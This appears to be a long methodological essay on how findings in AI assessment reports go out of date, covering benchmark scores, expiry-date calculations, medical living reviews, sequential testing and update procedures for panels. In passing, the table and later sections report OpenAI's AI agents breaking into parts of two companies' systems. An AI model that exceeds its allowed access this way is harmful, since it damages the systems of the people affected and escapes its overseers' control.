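Scores on Humanity's Last Exam need the same care. The UN panel reports a top score of 45%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 used tools, such as web search, and the 45% was probably scored without them, so the difference of 29 percentage points in four months probably overstates the gain. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gives the best scores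 around April 2026 as 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Comparing the two scores achieved with tools, 64.7% and 74.2%, gives a gain of 9.5 points in about seven months.

The UN panel's 45% was therefore about 12 points too low when it was printed, even without tools. The panel's chart used Epoch AI's data, which may not have included the newest models. A test date beside the number would have let a careful reader notice the problem.

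### Ten dated statements and what followed

The table lists ten statements that can be compared with a later measurement or event. They are not a random sample, so the share that no longer held cannot be generalized to AI reports as a whole.

| Statement | Date | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 80% success rate requires 25-minute software tasks (Bengio and colleagues) | February 2026 | METR measured just over three hours by May 2026, with a larger set of tasks | Overtaken |
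| AI cannot solve mathematics problems that need novel insight (Bengio and colleagues) | February 2026 | Best score on research-level FrontierMath problems reached 100% | Overtaken |
| 50% chance of 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030 (Bengio and colleagues) | Forecast made in 2025 | 52.4% on the old problems in April 2026, 88% on what were probably the corrected ones | Overtaken in substance, but the problems differ |
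| Top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam (UN panel) | July 2026 | 74.2% with tools in November 2026 | Overtaken, and too low when printed |
| 66% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 (Metaculus) | Around the start of 2025 | Under 50% on the old problems | Too high |
| Current systems lack the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks (Bengio and colleagues) | February 2026 | In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of two companies' systems | Weakened |
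| At least 700 million people use leading AI systems weekly (Bengio and colleagues) | February 2026 | The UN panel reported over a billion weekly users of conversational AI in July | Held as a minimum |
| The best models answer around 95% of GPQA Diamond's science questions (UN panel) | July 2026 | Best score now 97% | Held |
| AI cannot avoid false statements with very high reliability (Bengio and colleagues) | February 2026 | Best score on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, is 94% | Held, though "very high" has no number |
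| Two companies' models reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad (Bengio and colleagues) | February 2026 | Nothing that could change it | Held |

The statement about loss of control is the hardest to judge. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation with no clear way to regain control, and the companies did regain it. But a minister who quoted the February sentence in October to show there was nothing to worry about would have left out the most relevant evidence.

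The GPQA result held because a score of 95% can rise by only five points. The finding will stay roughly true for years, but it will become less and less useful for judging which systems are better.

### Which claims age fastest

"AI cannot yet do X" is the most fragile kind of finding, because one success refutes it. It may have been false even when it was written. Bengio and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on the examples and prompts a tester chooses, which makes it hard to prove that a system can't do something. The finding can also be refuted without a new model. Systems that reason step by step do better with more computing power per answer, so a customer with a larger budget may succeed where the tester failed.

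A claim about a success lasts much longer. If a system solved five of the six Olympiad problems in July 2025, later events can't change that. Somebody could still find that the marking was wrong or that the system had seen the answers in training. Readers may also infer too much from a success, for instance that any office could buy the same performance.

Authors can easily make a negative finding last by writing it in the past tense with its conditions. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* (2026), for example, Epoch AI says that no solution to any of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős "was known as of August 2026". A solution found in September wouldn't make that false, but an overlooked older one might, since in October 2025 GPT-5 found published solutions to several Erdős problems that a website still listed as open. A finding written this way still needs an expiry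 date. "None of the systems we tested in August could repair the program" will be true forever, but a minister can mistake it for a description of today.

Comparisons come next, since a change on either side can make them false. Claims about which model is most capable expire soonest. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's combined index of model capability for about a year after March 2023, but the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. A report with a two-month gap between cut-off and publication should probably not name a leader. Comparisons between countries change more slowly. The American share of the world's AI computing power, for example, depends on buildings and power lines, which take time to build.

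Figures for how common something is go out of date as quickly as adoption changes. The estimate of 700 million weekly users was out of date within months, but the sentence remained true because it said "at least". That wording helps only when the writers know which way the number is moving. Nobody can be sure whether the share of people who have lost money to AI-generated scams is rising or falling, so it is better to give the survey date and a plan to repeat the survey.

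A causal finding can remain accurate while becoming less relevant. An experiment in the first half of 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%. That remains a good estimate for those programmers with those tools, but it becomes less relevant as people adopt newer ones. An assessment should therefore list the tools and their release dates, and base the finding's expiry date on how quickly people replace the tools. A finding that depends more on institutions, such as how long regulators take to approve a medical device, may hold for years. Employment effects depend on both tools and institutions, so they are harder to date.

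Findings about rates of change often stay accurate longer than findings about levels. "The horizon doubles every seven months" remained a fair summary for several years, while the horizon grew from seconds to half an hour. But when a rate changes, all the forecasts based on it become wrong at the same time.

### Working out an expiry date

For a quantity that grows by doubling, the authors can calculate when a finding will stop being safe to use. If it doubles every *d* months, the time it takes to reach a threshold is

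*d* × log₂(threshold ÷ current value).

The number of doublings between two horizons is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Going from a horizon of 30 minutes to one of four hours is an eightfold increase, or three doublings, which takes 21 months if each doubling takes seven months and 12 months if each takes four.

The threshold should come from the decision that the finding informs. Suppose that most repairs to a ministry's software take an engineer up to four hours. If agents can only do repairs that would take an engineer half an hour, the ministry needs about as many engineers as before. Once agents can do four-hour repairs, its hiring plan is wrong. A ministry whose repairs take a week can wait longer before revising its plan, as the table shows.

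| Threshold, starting from 30 minutes | Doublings | At four months each | At seven months each | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 4 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| 4 hours | 3 | 12 months | 21 months | 9 months |
| 8 hours, a working day | 4 | 16 months | 28 months | 12 months |
| 40 hours, a working week | 6.3 | 25 months | 44 months | 19 months |

Uncertainty about the doubling time, *d*, matters more for distant thresholds because it is multiplied by the number of doublings. The estimate for the one-hour threshold is accurate to within about three months, but the estimate for a working week could be wrong by more than a year and a half.

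The starting value is uncertain too. METR's estimate of just over two hours for GPT-5, at 50% success, had a range of about one to four and a half hours, roughly a factor of two either way. If the 30-minute figure were equally uncertain, the true value could be from 15 minutes to an hour, and four hours would be two to four doublings away. Combining this range with the shortest and longest doubling times gives 8 months at the earliest and 28 at the latest.

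An assessment should normally set a finding's expiry date near the early end of the estimated range. Checking a finding too soon takes a few days' work, while a ministry that relies on it for too long may hire or dismiss the wrong people. The assessment should also count from the date of the test. If a system was tested in August 2025 and the finding was published in February 2026, counting from publication would make every expiry date six months late.

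In this case, even the early end, which took four months as the fastest possible doubling time, would have set the date too late. The rise from 25 minutes in August 2025 to just over three hours by May 2026 is nearly three doublings in about nine months, or one about every three months. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in between, and two points are weak evidence of a trend. But when the newest measurements show faster growth than the published range, authors should base the expiry date on the newer rate, even if they keep the older range in the text.

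The expiry date also depends on the success rate the reader requires. If a reader accepts a 50% success rate, the starting point in the Safety Report is just over two hours, which is less than one doubling from four hours. That finding would expire within four to seven months.

Test scores need different treatment, because they can't go above 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, the best score went from 64.7% to 74.2% in seven months. If it kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would reach 90% after another 12 months, in late 2027. Scores usually flatten as they near the top, so it may be better to assume that the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor. They rose from 0.647 / 0.353 ≈ 1.83 to 0.742 / 0.258 ≈ 2.88, a factor of 1.57. A score of 90% means odds of 9, which would take

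7 × log(9 ÷ 2.88) ÷ log(1.57) ≈ 18 months,

or until spring 2028. Both calculations use the same two scores, and the choice of curve moves the date by half a year. The score may also stop early. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions.

For comparison, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate* reports that GPT-5.4, asked in spring 2026, predicted 82% with tools by October 2027. A straight line to that figure passes through about 71% in November 2026, so progress to date has been a little faster than that forecast implied.

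### How long medical reviews last

Many findings have no doubling time, so the authors need to know how long similar findings have lasted. Medical researchers have measured this. For *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, published in 2007, Kaveh Shojania and colleagues followed 100 medical treatment reviews published between 1995 and 2005. They searched for newer studies and recorded the first sign that a review needed updating. A sign could be a change in statistical significance, a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect, or new evidence that altered how a doctor should use the treatment, such as a serious harm.

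The median review lasted 5.5 years before showing a sign that it needed updating, but 23% showed one within two years, 15% within one year, and 7% on the day they were published. Reviews of heart and circulation treatments went out of date faster than others, as did reviews whose original studies had disagreed. An AI panel could reasonably expect its own contested findings to go out of date faster too, and give them earlier expiry dates.

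The median alone would make a bad expiry date, because half of the findings would be out of date before it arrived. If findings fail at a steady rate with a half-life of *H*, the time until a share *s* of them has failed is

*H* × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)).

With a half-life of 5.5 years, this formula predicts that 22% fail within two years, close to what Shojania and colleagues found. An editor who will accept one stale finding in ten should therefore check medical reviews after about ten months. If AI findings had a half-life of one year, the same editor would need to check them every eight weeks, or every five months if one stale finding in four were acceptable.

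Nobody knows the half-life of AI findings, and it surely differs between a test score and a claim about clinical practice. A panel could measure it by repeating Shojania's study on its own past reports. It would take a hundred findings from the 2025 Safety Report, decide beforehand what would count as a sign that a finding was going out of date, and record when the first such sign appeared for each one. Two people could probably do this in a month, and the results would be more useful than general statements about the pace of AI.

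### Tests and models that go out of date

AI benchmarks also become less useful as they saturate, meaning that the best models' scores bunch together near the top. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Mubashara Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks that major developers had used in their technical reports. Nearly half were saturated, and older ones more often than newer ones. Benchmarks compiled by experts lasted better than those written by paid crowdworkers. Surprisingly, keeping the test questions secret made no detectable difference, although secrecy is the usual remedy for models that have memorised the answers. Secrecy may still make the scores more accurate without making the test last longer.

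A finding that rests on a benchmark should expire when the benchmark saturates, even if its planned expiry date is later. Errors in the benchmark can also make a finding out of date, as happened with FrontierMath. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from Backlist, a digest of posts about AI, notes that the corrected version raised scores but left the models in broadly the same order. The correction therefore invalidated a finding that a model had solved half the problems, but mostly preserved findings that one model was better than another.

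The models in a study may be out of date before anyone reads it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it ranked second among the 151 models that Epoch AI tracked. It now shares 44th place out of 242. If a researcher had tested it on release day and then spent months on the write-up and peer review, dozens of other models would have passed it by the time the study was published.

Some studies include old models from the start, because they are cheap to run and let researchers measure change over time. The paper on scientific forecasting came out in May 2026 and reports predictions from GPT-4o, then two years old, along with DeepSeek R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer GPT-5.4. The age of the model affected the result. When the researchers asked the models to predict global carbon dioxide emissions in 2027, the three older models stayed close to the historical trend and GPT-5.4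 predicted a slightly larger increase. Summarizing the result as "AI models give conservative forecasts" would mainly describe the older models.

An assessment can give the name and release date of the newest model in each study it cites. If all the evidence for a finding comes from models more than a year old, assessors should lower their confidence in it, because the evidence is indirect in GRADE's sense, and set an early expiry date.

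### Would officials use expiry dates as an excuse?

An expiry date gives officials who dislike a finding another way to dismiss it. If a panel finds in February that AI agents can break into hospital networks and sets the finding to expire in August, a health ministry with no money for security can wait six months and then say the evidence has lapsed. A government could also make a finding lapse by declining to pay for the check needed to renew it. Panel members who couldn't stop a finding might bargain for an early expiry date instead.

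Expiry dates could give officials an excuse to ignore a report. This is a serious objection, because industries have long been good at using honest uncertainty to delay action. But leaving the dates out doesn't remove the excuse, since any official can already dismiss a year-old report on AI by saying that the field moves fast, and will be right about some of its findings. Dates make it harder to dismiss all the findings at once, because they show which ones should last.

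Undated findings can also favour inaction. If a reassuring finding such as "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" has no date, officials can go on quoting it for years. Outdated reassurance can help those who want to do nothing as much as an expired warning can.

The wording of the expiry can prevent much of the abuse. "Expired" suggests that a finding has become false, when it only means that nobody has looked again. "Not checked since November 2025" is more accurate. The authors can also say what to assume in the meantime. AI capabilities seldom decline, so for a capability finding they could write:

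> After August 2026, assume that AI agents can do at least this much until a new assessment shows otherwise.

The official who waited for the hospital finding to lapse would then face a stronger warning. It isn't safe to assume the same for findings about how common a harm is, because better defences can make the harm less common. For these findings, authors should say that the figure may have risen or fallen, and the ministry has to decide whether to act on an old number.

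The panel can set expiry dates by type of finding before it starts drafting, so that members don't bargain over each one. It might give three months to a claim about the leading model, six months to a claim that AI can't do something, and a year to a usage figure. Where a trend has been measured, it can calculate the date instead. The fixed lengths are guesses until somebody measures the half-life of each type of finding. Findings that a system has done something need no expiry date, which leaves more time to check the others. If a panel dates two hundred findings but can check only thirty a year, most will lapse and readers will learn to ignore the dates. It would do better to date only the thirty that decisions depend on.

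## Keeping the report current after publication

Once a finding has an expiry date, somebody has to check it before that date and publish the result. Medical researchers have been trying to do this systematically since 2014, often without success, and the reasons they failed can help anyone planning to do the same for AI.

### How a living review works

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question using a published method. Most teams don't update their reviews after finishing them. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* covers 8,141 reviews of treatments and other interventions. Their authors had updated only 37% of them, after a median of nearly five years.

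Elliott, Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Living Systematic Reviews*, proposed that review teams search continuously, add new studies as they appear and publish the review online with version numbers. The amount of checking would depend on the size of the change. If a search finds no new studies, the team only updates the search date. If new studies leave the conclusion unchanged, an editor's approval may be enough. If the conclusion changes, outside experts review the new version quickly but thoroughly.

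In 2017 Elliott and others set three conditions for keeping a review "living", or continually updated, and Cochrane (2019) adopted them in its guidance. The question must be a priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence must be uncertain, and new studies that could change the answer must be likely. The question of whether AI tools make programmers faster probably meets all three. The finding that two companies' models reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad does not, because the evidence is strong and new studies are unlikely to change it.

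A Cochrane team with a living review searches the main databases and trial registers every month. It then posts one of three notes beside the review:

- It found nothing new, and the conclusions are up to date.
- It found new studies that are unlikely to change the conclusions, and will add them later.
- It found new studies that probably will change the conclusions, and expects to publish an update in a stated month.

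The team needs an editor's approval to choose the second note, because it means waiting. When the team posts a new note, the old one moves to a history section, so readers can see what the team knew in any given month. Teams that expect many new studies may publish updates at fixed intervals instead. In Cochrane's pilot, the review with the most new evidence was updated every four months.

Once a year, the team considers whether to keep updating the review. It should stop if the question no longer matters, if the evidence has become reasonably certain or if new research is no longer appearing. The team should write down these criteria for stopping before it starts the review. In the final version, it states when the review was living and why the updates ended.

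### How many reviews stayed alive

The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test of this system, since decisions were urgent and new trials appeared constantly. Cochrane published 25 living reviews on the disease. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) found that by June 2023, 13 of them had received no updates, eight had received one, and only four had received more than one. Six reviews included a commitment to update every four to six months, and one of the six met it.

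De Silva and colleagues then compared 16 of the reviews with a list of trials kept by the team behind Australia's national COVID-19 guideline. The reviews lacked 119 of the 241 relevant trials. More than half of these had come out after the latest version of the review, and nearly all the others had appeared while the review was awaiting publication.

The missing trials might not have changed any conclusions, and the authors interviewed thought their own conclusions still held. But readers couldn't know that, because only one of the 20 reviews still in living mode let them see evidence found after publication. One author complained that "nobody knows what we are thinking".

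The interviews with six authors also help explain the failures. As the pandemic eased, people went back to their normal jobs, funding ran out and the monthly screening became a burden. Publication slowed as well. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later. Over the whole period, the median time from search to publication was 152 days.

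De Silva and colleagues support living reviews, and two of them helped write Cochrane's guidance, so they had little reason to exaggerate how badly the reviews did. The living label may have helped a little, since authors updated almost half of these reviews within about three years, compared with 37% of Cochrane's intervention reviews over two decades.

Living reviews published elsewhere were no more dependable. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, counted 97 living reviews on COVID-19 by November 2022. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* examined 76 living reviews, mostly on COVID-19, and found a median of two publications per review, including published plans for reviews that had not yet appeared.

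Many living reviews perhaps shouldn't have been living reviews. *Compliance with existing standards* (Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues) found that 10 of 23 Cochrane living reviews clearly met the three conditions for a living review, and that none of 23 from other publishers did. In a check of ten reviews from 2025 and early 2026, four of five Cochrane reviews and one of five others met them.

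An AI panel can avoid some of this by making fewer promises. It could commit to updating only the thirty or so findings that have expiry dates, label those findings "living", print the date of the last check beside each, and remove the label from any finding after two missed checks. It should also secure the money for the checks before it publishes, because donors and members are most enthusiastic around the launch.

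### Fourteen versions of advice on COVID-19 drugs

The World Health Organization (WHO) kept updating its living guideline on COVID-19 drugs under the same pressure. It published the first version in September 2020 and the fourteenth in November 2023, an average of one every three months. Australia's guideline group published weekly updates in 2020.

The WHO reversed some of its advice in later versions. In November 2020 it advised against the antiviral drug remdesivir for patients in hospital. In 2022, with more trial results, it suggested the drug for people with milder illness at high risk of getting worse, and later that year for those with severe illness.

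Its advice on an antibody treatment, casirivimab-imdevimab, changed for a different reason. The WHO suggested the treatment for some patients in September 2021 and strongly advised against it a year later. The original trials were still sound, but the virus had changed, and in laboratory tests the antibodies worked poorly against omicron variants. Findings about AI often fail in the same way. A careful study of how well a safeguard stops attackers stays accurate for the attacks tested, but attackers move on to others.

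The WHO was also fast because it didn't always wait for journals to publish results. According to Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis*, a WHO working group organised four meta-analyses of drug trials in hospital patients while the trials were still running. A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. The trial teams supplied their results in an agreed form, and the WHO's guideline groups saw the combined results in confidence before publication.

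Planning an analysis before anyone knows the results also reduces bias, because nobody can choose the studies or outcomes to suit a preferred answer. AI researchers could do this when studying whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology. If testing institutes in five countries agreed on the substitute tasks and the measure of success before starting, a panel could combine their results within days. It would have to publish the data behind its finding soon afterwards so that readers could check it.

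### The trouble with looking repeatedly

Frequent checks make false findings more likely. Suppose an AI tool has no effect on how fast people work. A researcher who tests once, at the usual 5% threshold, has a 5% chance of finding an effect anyway. If she tests again whenever new data arrive, each test gives her another chance to make that mistake.

With five tests on five separate sets of data, the chance of at least one false positive would be

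1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

In a living review, each test includes all the earlier data, so the results are correlated. If the data arrive in equal batches, the correlation between the results at an earlier look *j* and a later look *k* is √(*j*/*k*), which is 0.89 for the fourth and fifth looks. This correlation lowers the chance of a false positive over five looks to about 14%. The chance rises to about 19% for ten looks and 25% for twenty. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated such figures in 1969.

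Sequential methods correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Statisticians first developed them for clinical trials, where doctors want to stop early if a treatment clearly works or does harm. The table shows two common sets of thresholds for five looks.

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
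| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Chance of any false positive | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's thresholds are the same at every test. O'Brien and Fleming's make it very hard to declare a result early, but the last test is almost as easy to pass as a single ordinary test.

Correcting for repeated testing can delay a true result. In *Living systematic reviews*, Simmonds, Salanti and colleagues (2017) applied four sequential methods to 23 trials of a treatment for bleeding ulcers, adding one trial at a time. The ordinary test gave a significant result after four trials. Two of the sequential methods needed 10 or 11 trials, and the other two needed 16 or 17. All 23 trials together suggest that the treatment halves the risk, so the ordinary test was right in this case.

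In *Should Cochrane apply error-adjustment methods when conducting repeated meta-analyses?*, Schmid and Chandler report that an expert panel consulted by Cochrane advised against these methods in most circumstances. The panel wanted each version of a review to give the best current estimate and its uncertainty, without dividing results into significant and non-significant. Reviewers also can't control when new trials appear, and different readers use the same review for different decisions. The panel made an exception for a series of trials that researchers plan in advance to analyse together.

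This is good advice for the text of a finding. If the best estimate of a productivity gain has moved from 10% to 14%, the panel should print 14% with its range, however many times it has checked the evidence. But a review trigger is a yes-or-no rule. If a panel tests thirty findings five times each at the 5% threshold, and nothing has changed, it should expect about four false alarms (30 findings × a 0.14 chance each). A panel that uses a statistical test as a trigger should correct the threshold for the number of tests.

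A newer method lets people look as often as they like. Seidler and colleagues describe a kind of living meta-analysis based on "e-values", which work like the winnings from a fair bet. Suppose an AI agent used to complete half of a ministry's software repairs, and its supplier says a new version completes 80%. The ministry starts with a score of 1. After each success it multiplies the score by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and after each failure by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the true rate is still 50%, the average multiplier is

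0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1,

so on average the score doesn't grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%, no matter how often the ministry looks. Seven successes in a row would take it to about 27, and so would nine successes and one failure.

Because of this freedom, the ministry may need more repairs to reach an answer than it would with a single test at a fixed time. Researchers have fully implemented the method in a living meta-analysis only once, for six trials of whether a vaccine protected healthcare workers from COVID-19.

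Sequential methods suit AI evidence when researchers keep asking the same question about a system that doesn't change, as in repeated trials of how one tool affects programmers or how much one model helps novices. If the developer replaces the model partway through, the analysis has to start again.

They don't suit the best score on a benchmark, because a higher score from a newer model isn't a repeat measurement of the old one. They also don't suit a finding that AI can't do something, since one confirmed success refutes it.

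### What the AI reports do between editions

The International AI Safety Report published two short Key Updates between its 2025 and 2026 editions. The first, on 15 October 2025, covered capabilities and risks, and the second, on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management. The first update came more than eight months after the January edition, but the second update and the next full edition, on 3 February 2026, both followed within sixteen weeks.

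The updates did contain new information. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year earlier. It also reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still bypass models' safeguards about half the time.

The second update is organised by type of safeguard, so readers of the January edition have to work out which of its sentences the new evidence affects. A one-page table could have listed which January findings had changed and which still held. The table would not need a new procedure, because the series already has one for short updates, with the same chair, writers and advisory panel as the full editions.

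The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses thematic briefs for urgent subjects. It published its first on 21 September 2026, about break-ins by OpenAI's AI agents that the company had disclosed two months earlier. Two months is less than half the median time Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews took from search to publication, though a brief on one incident is a much smaller job.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI labelled the brief an "advance unedited version". On the brief's web page, the panel promises to post updated versions at the same link and list earlier ones below. At the end of September, the page still had only the first version.

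Keeping the report at one link, with all the old versions available, is right because an official who saved the link will always find the newest text, and a critic can check what the panel wrote before. But readers would have to compare two long documents to see what had changed. When the panel posts a second version, it should start with a list of changes that separates corrections of fact from edits for style.

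The panel's main report also needs a timetable for updates. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* promises progressive updates throughout the year. A ministry that relies on the July figures can't plan around them because it doesn't know which findings the panel will check or when.

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) plans a report every five years. Its second report came out in September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT. Five years is far too long for anyone who wants to know what AI can do now, but it suits questions whose answers change slowly. The 2021 panel answered a list of standing questions, and later panels can answer them again to show how expert opinion has changed over decades.

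The Singapore Consensus, first published in May 2025, sets out priorities for AI safety research and is on a yearly update cycle. A list of priorities can last a year more easily than a list of test scores, because research problems usually stay open longer than record scores stand.

### An update rule for an AI report

A panel should publish its update rule with the first edition. Otherwise people will suspect, sometimes rightly, that it updates only the findings that suit it. The rule should name a person responsible for checking each of the thirty living findings.

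Suppose the panel checks ten of them every three months, ten every six months and ten once a year. That makes 70 checks a year. If each takes three working days, they add up to 210 days, or about one full-time job. A government-funded body could afford this, but it is too much for forty volunteers to fit around their other work.

Scheduled checks will miss sudden changes, so each finding also needs a review trigger, an event named in advance that obliges the authors to check the finding early. An outsider should be able to confirm that a trigger has occurred. People would argue about whether "significant progress in AI" had happened, and "a leading company releases a new model" would happen so often that they would stop responding. The table gives examples that avoid both problems.

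| Kind of finding | Trigger | Check within |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't do a particular task | An independent group confirms one success | 2 weeks |
| Task horizon | A new estimate whose whole range lies above the published figure | 1 month |
| Benchmark score | The makers correct the questions, or the best score passes 90% | 1 month |
| Effect on work or learning | A new controlled study larger than any the authors cited | 2 months |
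| Safety in real use | Documented evidence of an incident that the authors called unlikely | 2 weeks |
| Any finding | A journal retracts or corrects a study the authors relied on | 1 week |

The condition about the whole range is there because estimates of task horizons can be wrong by a factor of two. Without it, chance variation between two tests could set off the trigger.

Anyone should be able to report that a trigger has occurred, including the companies whose products the panel assesses. The secretariat would record each report and whether it decided a check was needed. This would make it harder for the panel to ignore unwelcome evidence and for a company to get a check by lobbying in private.

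The response to each check can follow the system Elliott and colleagues proposed. If the check finds nothing that matters, one editor records the date. If a number changes but the conclusion doesn't, the chapter's authors and an editor approve the new number. If the conclusion might change, the panel marks the finding "under review" at once and asks outside reviewers to look at the new evidence. It then asks every member for a private judgement, because their agreement to the old sentence doesn't cover a new one with a different meaning.

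The panel then enters the result in a public change log. The entries below are invented, but they use real findings from the 2026 Safety Report and real later events.

| Date | Finding | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | AI systems succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of 25 minutes | Revised to just over three hours | METR tested a newer model on a larger set of tasks |
| 1 July 2026 | 50% chance of a 55% score on FrontierMath by 2027 | Withdrawn | The forecast was about a set of problems with many errors, which Epoch AI has since corrected |
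| 3 August 2026 | At least 700 million people use leading AI systems weekly | Updated, same conclusion | The UN panel reported over a billion weekly users of conversational AI |
| 1 October 2026 | Current systems lack the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks | Under review | AI agents broke into parts of two companies' systems; result due by 2 November |

Like Cochrane's notes, these entries should stay in the log after newer ones appear. Each version of the report also needs a number and a date, so that people can cite the version they read. *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024) recommends replacing or removing words such as "recently" in the text. A reader in October can't tell whether "recently" meant January or the previous summer.

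"Withdrawn" should mean that the panel no longer stands behind a finding, whereas an expired finding may still be true. The withdrawn sentence should stay on the page, struck through, with the reason beside it, because officials will have copied it into their own documents. If the panel deleted it, someone looking for the source of the quotation would not find it and might assume they had the wrong edition.

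When a study is retracted, Cumpston and Flemyng tell reviewers to remove data that appear to be wrong or fabricated, report the removal, and check other studies by the same researchers. An AI panel would also have to check its other findings, since several may rely on the same study.

Minority statements can go out of date too. When a contested finding changes, the secretariat should send the new wording to the dissenters and give them ten working days to keep, revise or withdraw their statement. Other members should have the same ten days to join it or write a new one.

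If a new survey of working hours undercut the imagined statement by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, for example, they might withdraw it, or keep their conclusion and give other reasons. The panel shouldn't decide for them. If they don't reply, the panel can print "written about the version of 3 February 2026" above the statement, so that readers don't take it for a comment on the new text.

Frequent changes could annoy the people the report is for. A ministry can't rewrite its hiring plan every month, and an official who gets thirty alerts will stop opening them. The panel can publish routine changes on a fixed day each month and send alerts only when a conclusion changes. It should make exceptions for withdrawn findings and urgent warnings.

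### Speed, tired reviewers and AI screening

Outside review takes time, so a panel assessing AI may be tempted to skip it for updates. Skipping it does no harm when only the search date changes, but it is risky when a conclusion changes, because the first reports of a breakthrough or an accident often leave out something important, such as how much computing power a model used. The "under review" label lets the panel warn readers on the day the news arrives and still take a month to judge it.

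Reviewers get tired. Cochrane advises editors to recruit a group for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and to show them a version with the changes marked so they can concentrate on those. A panel assessing AI could do the same and pay its reviewers. But people who read the same finding every three months may stop noticing its weaknesses, so it would be sensible each year to replace a third of the reviewers and have someone new read the whole text.

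Software can do part of the searching. In Cochrane's pilot, information specialists spent between 30 minutes and six hours processing each month's search results. A program that recognises randomised trials can remove around 30% of the records before anyone reads them, but Cochrane considers it worthwhile only for searches that return about 100 or more records a month.

Large language models can now do much more of the screening. In 2025 Christian Cao and colleagues tested otto-SR, a system they had built to carry out medical reviews with these models. It kept 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for the usual method of two human screeners. Both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant ones.

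Those figures may not carry over to AI assessments. Medical trials have registers, standard summaries and familiar designs. Much of the evidence on AI appears in company documents, preprints and blog posts, which often describe their methods in different ways or leave them out. Letting a company's model decide which studies of that company's products the panel will read also creates a conflict of interest. Running two models from competing companies, and keeping any study that either one selects, would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

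The panel should therefore have people check a random sample of what the software rejects. If they read 300 rejected records and find nothing relevant, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the rejected records are relevant. If the software rejected 5,000 records, it could still have missed up to about 50 relevant studies. For the findings that matter most, the panel should also ask specialists who disagree with one another which new studies it has overlooked.

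## One finding rewritten from start to finish

Whether AI is reducing employment among young workers is a good test of the whole procedure because researchers disagree about it, the best-known figure changed during 2026, and governments have decisions to make about training and education.

The executive summary of the 2026 Safety Report (Bengio et al.) says that early evidence shows "no effect on overall employment". It also reports "some signs of declining demand for early-career workers in some AI-exposed occupations", such as writing. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations "have seen relative employment declines", while Danish studies show effects near zero.

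Both passages have a small fault that a check against the evidence would have caught. Bengio and colleagues take their evidence on writing from online freelance markets, where one study found that writing jobs on one platform fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release. As they describe it, that study isn't about early-career workers, and the studies of early-career workers cover exposed occupations in general. The UN panel introduces its comparison as evidence on "productivity impacts", although the results concern employment, hours, wages and hiring.

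### The studies

Much of the American evidence comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used these records and was available before the Safety Report's evidence cut-off. Its August 2026 revision extended the data to June 2026. The Danish evidence comes from Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025).

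The Banque de France published *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* in October 2026. Statistics Canada published Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* in January 2026 and a second study in November, which MoneySense covers in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

| Study | What it compares | People and period | Result |
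|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, November 2025 | Occupations, after allowing for changes at each firm | American employees, to September 2025 | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations down 16% relative to others |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, August 2026 | Occupations, without that adjustment | 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees a month, November 2022 to June 2026 | Same group 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace; no comparable gap for experienced workers |
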